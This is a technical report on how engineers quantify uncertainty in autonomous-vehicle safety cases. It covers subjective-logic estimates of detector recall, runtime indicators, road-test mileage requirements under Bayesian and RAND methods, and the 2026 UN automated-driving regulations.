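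A recall of 25% is inadequate, and even the top of the interval, 44%, is far below the 65% for clear days. It makes more sense to exclude these conditions from the operating domain straight away and run further tests to find out how bad the problem is. Measuring a recall near 25% to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 independent people. The restriction works only if the car can recognise fog, which needs separate evidence.

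For other situations, there is hardly any evidence on which to base a restriction or an improvement. The images included one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Plain counting gives a recall of 0%. The opinion gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which describes a single observation more accurately, but the 0.33 comes almost entirely from the default base rate. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expected recall for people in fog from 0.217 to 0.283, but makes almost no difference on clear days.

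Wrong labels can do more harm. When the car is unsure of the conditions, *CUBICS* splits each observation between them. If the probability of fog is 80%, a missed person counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in the other condition. To test the effect of errors, the researchers deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog. They conclude that such mistakes mainly make situations look more alike and do not create false precision.

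The formulas suggest that labelling errors matter more where data are scarce. If 1% of the clear-day results were mislabelled as fog at dawn or dusk, they would add about 28 hits and 15 misses to the existing 5 and 17. The expected recall would rise from 0.25 to 0.51, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. A labelling error too small to notice in the clear-day data could therefore remove the reason for the restriction.

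Dividing the data too finely leaves many situations with no examples. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the images. Coarse divisions can still hide a cluster of failures, such as failures to detect people in dark clothing at night. The method also never discards old observations, so results recorded when a camera lens was new would still count in full after years of wear on the lens.

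### Updating the argument while the car drives

Engineers can attach safety performance indicators to the claims in an assurance case to notice when the case stops being valid after release. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, defines these indicators as metrics with a threshold. Crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes them as a way to check whether the assumptions behind a safety case still hold. Leading indicators, such as detection errors, can give a warning before harm happens, whereas lagging indicators, such as accident counts, record it afterwards.

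The construction-zone study uses a leading indicator for its claim about the cone detector. A monitor counts a video frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor groups frames into non-overlapping windows of ten and turns each window into an opinion. If none of the ten frames is a violation, the opinion has a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If two are violations, belief falls to 0.67, disbelief rises to 0.17 and uncertainty stays the same.

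Each new window then changes the opinion about the claim in two steps:

new opinion = penalty(old opinion + window opinion)

The plus sign stands for cumulative fusion, which adds together the observations behind the two opinions. The penalty moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the window opinion, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The penalty comes from an earlier paper by Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*.

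An invented example starts from a belief of 0.85 and assumes that the share of belief moved equals the window's disbelief. The last column shows the belief under ordinary counting with no penalty.

| After | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Belief without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.850 |
| Ten clean frames | 0.880 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.880 |
| Ten more clean frames | 0.900 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.900 |
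| Eight clean, two violations | 0.738 | 0.233 | 0.029 | 0.886 |
| Ten clean frames | 0.771 | 0.204 | 0.025 | 0.900 |

Clean driving raises belief slowly because ten frames add little to the existing evidence. Two violations immediately lower it by much more than ten clean frames raise it. With the penalty, belief takes twelve clean windows to return to 0.900, instead of one.

Uncertainty falls at every step, including the one where belief drops by 0.16. The researchers saw the same pattern in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scenario, several violations left the claim with less belief and less uncertainty than at the start. In another, without violations, belief rose as uncertainty fell. A short night-time drive supplied too little evidence for a conclusion. Lower uncertainty therefore does not show that a car is safer, since it may only mean that there is more evidence of the detector's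 weakness.

### What a clean frame is worth

The rule for clean frames is lenient. A frame with no cones counts as clean, so belief in the cone detector would grow even while the car drove on a motorway without any. A frame with ten cones also counts as clean if the detector misses four of them, so a detector that found 60% of the cones in every such frame would never cause a violation, although the original claim rests on a recall of 95.7%.

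The update also mixes units, because the 2,440 observations from before release are cones and the new ones are frames. Adding ten clean frames to the original counts would raise belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9560. The uncertainty that the researchers added by hand gives the frames much more influence, so this judgement partly determines how quickly the argument responds to new frames.

### A penalty outside Bayes' theorem

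The researchers deliberately depart from Bayes' theorem. They treat a violation as a signal that requires prompt action, and the absence of violations as only weak evidence that builds up over time. Ordinary counting reacts less and less as data accumulate. After 100,000 clean frames, it would take thousands of violations to lower belief by a few percentage points, and by then the car might have driven for many minutes with a blocked camera.

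The penalty makes sense as an alarm, but the result is hard to interpret as an estimate of performance because, unlike in ordinary counting, it depends on the order of the windows. In the invented example, the window with violations came after two clean ones, and belief ended at 0.738. If that window had come first, belief would have ended at 0.786.

Long drives create a bigger problem, because the penalty stays just as strong while each clean frame counts for less as the total grows. If every hundredth frame were a violation, the penalty rule from the example would lower belief to about 0.09 after 12,000 frames, or 20 minutes at ten frames a second. The researchers mention discounting evidence over time for indicators that update rarely. Something similar would help here, because old observations would no longer slow the recovery of belief after a violation.

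They also suggest acting only when a drop persists, so that the car doesn't switch back and forth. A fleet operator could also keep an ordinary count, because the penalised belief can trigger an inspection but cannot show whether the detector meets an acceptance criterion. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews other ways to keep a safety case current, including automatic changes to its argument when the car detects a hazard.

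### Cones in one frame are not separate trials

Like neighbouring video frames, ten cones in one image share the same light, the same camera and often the same obstruction, but all these formulas count them as ten separate observations. A standard correction for grouped samples divides the number of observations by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 2,440 cones came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 660 independent cones. The uncertainty would rise from 0.0008 to 0.003, and the 95% interval would be almost twice as wide.

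Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception, gives the example of a detector that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent of one another, given that it is raining, but errors caused by the car's reflective paint continue for as long as the car is in view. The misses in the construction-zone study probably persisted in the same way, since the researchers attribute them to cones that hid one another. Their method nevertheless assumes that the windows are independent, which they hope to change.

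Subjective logic can combine overlapping evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulative fusion for sources with no evidence in common and averaging fusion for dependent ones. Suppose two reports each list 90 hits and 10 misses. Cumulative fusion halves the uncertainty from 0.020 to 0.010 if the reports describe different images, while averaging fusion leaves it at 0.020 if they describe the same ones. The engineer still has to know which case applies, and checking for shared images is not enough, because errors on two drives through the same fog may have a common cause even though the images differ.

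*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much test driving a set of redundant sensors would need. It finds such tests feasible if the sensors' errors depend only weakly on one another.

### Missing labels on the road

The simulator stores the position of every cone, so missed detections can be identified. On a real road, the car has only its own sensors, and if none of them detects a cone, there is no record of the miss.

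*Failing to Learn* (2017) looks for inconsistencies in a detector's output. If the detector finds an object in some frames but loses it in between, a tracker and a pair of stereo cameras can reveal the gap without human labels. But the method cannot find an object that the detector never detects.

A check that reveals only some of a detector's misses biases its measured recall upwards. If a detector finds 95 of 100 cones and the check reveals three of the five misses, the measured recall is 95/98, or 96.9%, instead of 95%. Checking a million more cones the same way would bring the uncertainty close to zero, but the estimate would still be too high. People can label a sample of the recordings afterwards to help measure the bias, but that is too late for an update during the drive.

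### When a miss becomes a hazard

Most misses cause no accident, because the person is far away or the miss lasts for a single frame. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates how perception errors lead to failures of the whole vehicle. In its motorway example, only 19.9% of severe perception errors could cause such a failure, because the rest occurred when there was no dangerous traffic situation. The calculation assumes that misses are equally common at every speed, which may not be entirely true.

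How long a detector misses an object can matter more than how often it misses. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated driving behind another vehicle and found that raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

A detector with higher recall can be more dangerous than one with lower recall if it misses many frames in a row. Suppose a car approaches a person at 20 m/s and its detector processes 100 frames in ten seconds. A detector that misses every second frame has a recall of 50%, but the car travels only about 4 metres between detections. A detector that misses 20 frames in a row and finds the person in the other 80 has a recall of 80%, but the car travels about 40 metres without detecting the person.

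The Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 could have scored high recall on that approach in a test that counted any detection as correct. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked the pedestrian until the crash but did not predict the path correctly or slow down in response.

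A safety case can narrow the difference by counting events closer to the harm, such as the detector missing a person within braking distance for more than half a second. *CUBICS* could use such events instead of single detections, and it suggests weighting misses by severity. Severe events are rarer, so the estimate would be more uncertain, but it would measure a quantity more relevant to safety.

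### From one detector to the whole argument

The detector's opinion supports only one of many claims. Herd and colleagues extend the calculation to a complete argument by giving each inference two opinions, one for when the evidence holds and one for when it does not. Suppose the evidence about cones has an expected value of 0.956. The car is judged 90% likely to handle construction zones safely if that evidence holds, and 20% likely if it does not. The claim that the car handles construction zones safely then has an expected value of 0.956 × 0.9 + 0.044 × 0.2, or about 0.87.

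The 0.956 comes from 2,440 cones, but the 90% and 20% may be one engineer's guess, and the result is 0.87 either way. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object to numerical confidence in general because a number does not show how someone arrived at it. They propose calling a claim true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict, and uncertain otherwise. If the justification for an inference is uncertain, so is the conclusion, however good the supporting evidence.

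By this rule, the claim about construction zones would stay uncertain until someone justified the step from finding cones in test images to driving safely past them. The numerical method can at least estimate whether another 1,000 images of fog would help more than a better camera, which the rule cannot do. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a real case. Engineers could use its estimates to decide what to test next and still refuse to accept the claim while its weakest inference rests on a guess.

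## Road-test mileage: how prior confidence changes the distance required

Engineers can drive the complete vehicle and count what goes wrong, instead of guessing how the detector, planner and brakes combine. The distance required makes this difficult. The United States has about one road death per 92 million miles driven, and a single test car going non-stop at 25 mph would take about 420 years to cover that distance. Whether a shorter test is enough depends on what the engineers already have reason to believe about the car.

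### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated the distance for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their benchmark was the US death rate of 2013, when 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the test vehicles cause no deaths, the number of miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F)

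where C is the confidence level and F the death rate per mile. With C = 95% and F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, n is 275 million miles. This is the zero-failure bound behind the rule of three, with miles as the trials. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

A test requires the fewest miles when no deaths occur. To estimate a death rate near the benchmark to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths, which would take 400 years.

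Testing the rate of more frequent events takes less driving. The same formula gives about 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. But a low crash rate is good evidence about deaths only if the share of crashes that kill someone is the same as for human drivers. A car that never hits anything while parking but sometimes fails to detect pedestrians at high speed would have a low crash rate and a high death rate.

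ISO 21448 uses a more frequent event in its example of automatic emergency braking, where the system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental work through this example and review proposals for reducing the test distance. Every proposal had substantial gaps, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

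### Stating one belief and assuming the worst about the rest

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers know about the car before the test. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge, but normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody has evidence for that much detail, and when a test produces no deaths, the invented details can determine the result.

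Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states a prior confidence θ that the car meets its engineering goal, a death rate of ε or lower. In the main example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The assessor also sets a lowest conceivable rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can fail however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim given the test results.

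For a test without deaths, the worst prior allows only two death rates. It puts the probability θ exactly at the goal, because of all the rates that meet the goal, this one makes a clean test least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the claimed rate p, where the claim is false but a clean test is as likely as it can be. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after n clean miles is

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

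Dividing the probability that the claim is true by the probability that it is false gives the odds:

odds after the test ≈ θ ÷ (1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

The clean miles therefore multiply the prior odds. Setting the result equal to c ÷ (1 − c), where c is the required confidence, and solving for n gives

miles = ln[(c ÷ (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

A required confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The table shows the distance needed to claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues report the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the others follow from the formula.

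| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Prior odds | Factor needed from clean miles | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 | 273 million |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4.75 | 144 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The required distance equals RAND's 275 million miles when prior confidence is about 49.5%. An assessor who thinks the car will probably miss its goal needs more test miles than RAND requires, while one who is already 95% confident needs no road test.

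The 95% figure has a different meaning in each method. In RAND's, it describes the test procedure. In the calculation by Zhao and colleagues, it is the minimum probability, given the assessor's prior, that the fleet is no more deadly than human drivers. This probability is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it is only as reliable as the prior.

Even 69 million miles would take the 100-car fleet more than three years. The method is more practical for vehicles with less demanding targets, such as farm or factory vehicles in restricted areas. With a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, a claim of one in 1,000 miles and 90% prior confidence, about 830 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 under RAND's method.

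### Claims close to the goal or beyond it

The formula divides by p − ε, the difference between the claimed rate and the goal, so the required distance grows without limit as the claimed rate approaches the goal. With 90% prior confidence, the method requires more miles than RAND's if the claimed rate is less than about a third higher than the goal.

If the assessor's only prior belief is that the vehicle probably meets the goal of no more than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, no mileage can support a stricter claim, such as 0.5. That belief is consistent with a prior that rules out any rate below 1.09. Under such a prior, the stricter claim has a probability of zero, which Bayes' theorem cannot raise.

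Zhao and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the conclusion never goes beyond the stated beliefs. An assessor with evidence for a stricter bound can add that bound as another constraint. Without it, an assessor using the method would have to reject the claim even after a trillion miles without a death, which would convince almost anyone. Under RAND's method, 60 billion such miles would be enough to accept it.

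Which prior is worst also depends on what the assessor is calculating. After 500 million clean miles, the prior that is worst for the 95% claim gives an expected rate of 1.14 deaths per 10 billion miles, but another prior that fits the same beliefs gives 1.88. An assessor who reused the first prior to estimate expected deaths would think the estimate was cautious when it was far too low.

### After a death or a logged failure

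With 90% prior confidence, a single death during testing raises the distance needed to claim human-level safety from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. In a Bayesian calculation that starts with all fatality rates equally plausible, the distance would be about 435 million miles.

The increase is so large because the death changes which prior is worst. The method now puts the 90% prior confidence at the lowest conceivable rate, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so it is very strong evidence that the car is not that safe. The result therefore depends on the lower limit chosen for the rate, which hardly mattered before. If the assessor sets the limit at 10⁻¹² instead, the distance falls to about 920 million miles. No road test could show which limit is right. The developers may also have to redesign the car after a death, which could make the earlier data obsolete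 (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*).

How a failure is recorded also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a runtime monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor makes at most 1.09 errors in 10 billion decisions. After enough correct decisions to reach 95% confidence, the monitor makes one error.

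If the log records only that an error occurred, a finite number of further correct decisions restores 95% confidence. If it also records that the error was a needless intervention, confidence drops to zero and no amount of correct operation restores it. This happens because the assessor has set a minimum only for the total error rate, which allows a prior in which a monitor that meets the goal occasionally misses a hazard but never intervenes needlessly. Under that prior, a needless intervention proves that the monitor does not meet the goal.

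The vaguer log thus leads to the more favourable conclusion, even though the assessor used it conservatively. The assessor can solve this problem by setting a minimum rate for each type of error, provided there is evidence for both minimums.

### Old mileage after retraining

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same. Retraining a component to reduce its uncertainty produces a new version, and the old version's mileage counts as evidence for the new one only to the extent that the assessor trusts the comparison between them. Zhao and colleagues express this trust as φ, the probability that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old one's.

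With θ = 90% and φ = 80%, the worst prior consists of three possibilities:

| Possibility | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Both versions exactly meet the goal | 70% |
| Both versions are slightly worse than the claim | 10% |
| The old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than the claim | 20% |

Clean miles with the old version make the middle possibility less likely. They don't help rule out the last possibility, because an almost perfect old version would also have a clean record. Ruling it out requires driving the new version.

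In the paper's example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim of human-level safety. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million (the formula gives 177 million). The next table uses the formula to show how much the old mileage reduces the distance the new version must drive.

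| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed, ignoring the old mileage | New miles needed, counting it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million | 60 million |
| 95% | 112 million | 72 million | 40 million |
| 90% | 144 million | 117 million | 28 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million | 17 million |

At 80%, the 69 million old miles are worth only 17 million new ones. The new version then needs more than twice the distance that the old one needed from scratch, because it starts from lower confidence. Confidence that the old version met the goal started at 90%. For the new one, the assessor has stated only that it is probably no worse, which guarantees no more than 70%. If the reasons for the original 90% apply equally to the new version, it makes more sense to start again from 90% and drive 69 million miles.

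More clean miles with the old version do not always reduce the testing the new version needs. At 99% prior confidence, about 93 million clean miles with the old version would make new testing unnecessary. At 80%, the new version would need at least about 161 million test miles however far the old version had driven, and this would rise to about 258 million after 10 billion clean miles with the old version. Such a long clean record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, which makes it more likely, under the worst prior, that the new one is worse.

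φ can easily be too high, because a retrained component can have a lower error rate and still make the car more dangerous. Suppose a detector misses one hazard in 1,000 and a separate safety subsystem catches 99% of the misses, leaving one uncaught hazard in 100,000. Retraining halves the misses, but the remaining ones are harder to catch, and the subsystem catches only 97% of them. Uncaught hazards rise to 1.5 in 100,000.

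Developers have to report disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over, and these have become rarer as the software has matured. Zhao and colleagues warn that a decline over many updates does not show that the latest update is an improvement. Better software may also make safety drivers less attentive, so they notice fewer of the dangerous situations that remain.

Simulations before release and repeats of old test cases on the new version could provide more direct evidence for φ. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) provides a template for arguing that a change is adequate and that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly. Using such evidence to raise φ from 80% to 99% would shorten the required road test by about 158 million miles, so an assessor should examine the evidence as closely as the road test.

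### From winter to summer

The same question arises when an unchanged car moves to new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They count scenarios (short sequences of traffic events) instead of miles. In their example, 14% of the winter scenarios are adverse, for instance because of rain or poor visibility, compared with 9% in summer.

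On this basis, they assume 90% confidence that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter, and 80% confidence, for each season, that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to about 89.9%, as would about 120 more summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds very little.

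The 90% figure is again a judgement, and fewer adverse scenarios do not guarantee fewer failures. Suppose the car fails in 50 of 100,000 adverse scenarios and 5 of 100,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is then 11.3 per 100,000 in winter and 9.1 in summer. But if summer brings more cyclists and the rate in ordinary scenarios rises to 8 per 100,000, the overall summer rate is 11.8, higher than in winter.

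Keeping separate records for each situation, as Herd and colleagues do for detectors, would help reveal such a difference, provided the records included cyclists. The study leaves software changes to future work, so it does not yet cover a car retrained for the new season.

### Where 90% could come from

Raising prior confidence from 90% to 91% reduces the required distance from 69 to about 58 million miles, which saves the 100-car fleet half a year of driving. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to be optimistic, so their prior confidence needs evidence that an outsider can check.

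Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of dangerous faults. If 18 of 20 had, the observed share would be 90%, but with so few systems, the 95% lower bound is about 72%. A prior confidence of 72% requires 185 million miles. For learned driving software, it is also hard to say which earlier systems are similar enough to count.

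Simulation can strengthen the prior, but by RAND's method, supporting the goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles with 90% confidence would take 21 billion simulated miles without a death. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. The simulator would also have to produce fatal situations as often as real roads do, including those its designers never considered.

In practice, the figure would probably come from experts. Salako and Muhammad describe formal methods of eliciting it, such as asking experts how much a particular failure would surprise them given the test results. These methods reduce bias and make the judgement easier to examine, but they do not produce a single correct number. Where several values are defensible, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation with each. The required distance falls from 194 million miles at 70% to 69 million miles at 90%.

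The goal of a 100-fold improvement in safety may also be unachievable for reasons unrelated to the software. RAND's benchmark includes every road death, whoever was at fault. If even 2% of these deaths are caused by other drivers' mistakes and no automated car could prevent them, an automated car cannot be 100 times safer than a human driver by this measure. Counting only the deaths that the automated car causes would avoid the problem, but the human benchmark would then also have to count only the deaths that the human driver causes.

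### When a better component justifies a higher prior

The prior confidence concerns the whole car, so a better component raises it only if that component was the reason for doubt. In a hypothetical car, a detector misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 miles, a simple safety subsystem fails to stop the car in a small share of these cases, and one in 100 of those failures kills someone. To meet the goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, the subsystem must fail in no more than about one in 10,000 of the detector's misses.

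Suppose the engineers are 60% confident that the subsystem is that reliable and think it otherwise fails in one case in 100. They are then also 60% confident that the car meets the goal, so it must drive 235 million clean miles. Measuring the detector's miss rate more precisely would not change that distance. Halving the miss rate would not change it either, because a car with the unreliable subsystem would still be about 46 times as deadly as the goal allows. If verification raises confidence in the subsystem to 90%, the distance falls to 69 million miles.

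The example shows why Zhao and colleagues expect strong prior confidence to come mainly from safety subsystems that use no machine learning. Such a subsystem might only bring the car to a safe stop, which would make it simple enough to specify and verify by conventional methods. Bloomfield and colleagues give a template for arguing that a safety monitor is adequate. The template has separate guards for the surroundings, the health of the system and the vehicle's behaviour, and it requires a justification that the guards are sufficient together.

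The subsystem is harder to keep simple in a car than in a machine that is safe as soon as it stops. It has to detect a hazard to know when to stop the car, and if it gets its list of objects from the main detector, it will miss whatever that detector misses. Conventional verification of a braking rule is strong evidence that the rule works when its inputs are correct, but showing that the inputs are correct takes a separate argument.

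Better uncertainty estimates can help with those inputs. If a monitor reliably flags when the detector's output is uncertain, the subsystem can respond without recognising the object. Prior confidence in the subsystem could then rise, but typical monitor tests include a few hundred failures at most. They support a catch rate of only about 90%, far from the one failure in 10,000 that the example requires.

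### From a component's error rate to the vehicle

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to make this step systematic, and present their work as a source of the prior knowledge that the 2020 method needs. They begin with the hazards of the whole vehicle. A team examines the data passing between components and asks what would happen if a value were wrong or late. The team puts the answers into a fault tree, then works down it from a tolerable accident rate to find each component's maximum error rate.

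To check whether a learned classifier stays within its limit, the researchers divide its possible inputs into small cells and weight each cell's error rate by the share of inputs that fall in it, much as Herd and colleagues do with driving situations. The shares come from data on how people will use the vehicle. The researchers measure each cell's error rate by varying an input slightly and counting how often the classifier gets it wrong. On a simple test problem with 62,500 cells, the method gave an error rate of 0.49%, compared with 1.8% on the ordinary test data.

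They also report an upper bound of 0.4899% on this estimate, which is hardly above the estimate. But the variance they list, 0.000004, would give an upper bound of about 0.88% by their own formula. Either the listed figure is a standard deviation or the bound is too low. Anyone using the bound to set a prior confidence would need to know which.

For camera images, there are too many cells to examine them all, so the researchers test a sample. Most cells contain no labelled image, so the method treats the classifier's majority vote as the correct answer. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign for another sign throughout such a cell, the method counts every answer as correct. The researchers acknowledge that finding these cells would require another detection method or human labels.

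They applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a small wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. For the robot, they also tried adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand small changes to its input. The network's average precision, a common accuracy score for detectors, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that this kind of trade-off can make a system less reliable overall. An assessor who assumed that the more robust network was no worse overall would have set φ too high.

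Dong and colleagues assess only classification and leave the arguments about object location, detection speed and tracking to future work. In a car, each of these would need its own branch of the fault tree. An error rate of one input in 200 is also very far from one death in 9 billion miles, so nearly all of the reduction would have to come from the rest of the tree, including the safety subsystem and the many errors that are harmless.

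## Approval rules and the record of a driverless fleet

Requiring 275 million miles without a death would keep a car off the market for years, and every software change would put part of that evidence in doubt. The main rules instead require an assurance case, which vehicle regulators call a safety case, and monitoring after release. They leave much of the judgement about residual uncertainty to the manufacturer and whoever reviews its case. Waymo's driverless taxis have covered more than 200 million miles, so their record is the best public test of such judgements.

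### Standards that leave the number to the developer

ISO 21448, published in 2022, requires developers to set an acceptance criterion for each function, as in its emergency-braking example, and argue that the residual risk meets it. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, requires a safety case but leaves the developer to decide and defend what counts as safe enough.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) explain its scope in *What's Really Different with AI?*. The specification defines an AI model as one that produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This includes a pedestrian detector fitted to images and a traditional expert system that draws logical conclusions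 from a knowledge base, but not a brake controller that only follows written rules.

Engineers who apply ISO/PAS 8800 must already have safety requirements for the whole vehicle and then trace them down to the AI component, but the specification gives no method for this. For example, given a limit on how often the vehicle may hit a pedestrian, they must work out how many pedestrians the detector may miss. Dong and colleagues attempted this step with fault trees. Nolte and colleagues add that components that retrain themselves in use can be subject to other requirements. This could matter for a controller like Li and colleagues', which learns tyre forces as the car drives.

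### The United Nations rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two instruments that cover complete automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, as in the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate treaty whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

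As of early December 2026, neither Regulation 185 nor the global technical regulation had changed what a manufacturer must do. The United Nations (2026) sent out Regulation 185 on 30 July, which gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027. The global regulation takes effect only where a country adopts it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into American law, though it may still influence American regulators.

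Both instruments require manufacturers to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety management system, which covers the company's processes, and a safety case, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The draft that Sidley analysed also requires evidence that simulations are credible, as well as monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. It contains general rules, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but it sets no numerical performance requirements and does not mandate any technology. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict tests with a pass mark (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation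 Document for the ADS Regulations*).

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides how safe is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published standard (2022) | The developer, for each function |
| UL 4600 | Published standard (first edition 2020) | The developer, in the safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published specification (2024) | The vehicle-level analysis that precedes it |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approved in June 2026, open to objections until late January 2027 | The manufacturer argues that it matches a competent and careful driver, and an authority reviews the argument |
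| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Approved in June 2026, awaiting national adoption | As above, with the reviewer depending on the country |

None of these documents specifies a benefit for lower uncertainty, such as a set reduction in test mileage. Suppose two detectors each find 95% of people, one in a test with 200 people and the other in a test with 20,000. The 95% lower confidence bounds on their recall are about 92% and almost 95%. Only the second detector would meet a requirement of 94% recall with 95% confidence. Without such a requirement, the larger test helps only if a claim in the safety case depends on the difference and the reviewer notices.

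The comparison with a human driver also leaves room for interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly or combine approaches, and the guidance favours none of these. The choice can determine whether a car passes. If average drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles and careful drivers have two, a car with three would pass a comparison with average drivers but fail one with careful drivers. The full guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 13 November 2026, is meant to make authorities apply the rules more consistently.

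Regulation 185 still has gaps. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, British officials listed requirements with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. In these places, a manufacturer could meet the text without anyone having agreed what evidence is enough.

### What 200 million miles can show

Waymo publicly argues for keeping its cars on the road largely by comparing them with human drivers. In a statement quoted by The Independent, the company put its rate of crashes that injure pedestrians at a twelfth of the human benchmark, without giving a confidence interval. The interval's width depends on the number of crashes behind the ratio. The table illustrates this with invented counts and treats the human rate as exactly known.

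| Crashes recorded | Crashes expected at the human rate | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2-fold to 470-fold |
| 5 | 60 | 5-fold to 37-fold |
| 20 | 240 | 8-fold to 20-fold |

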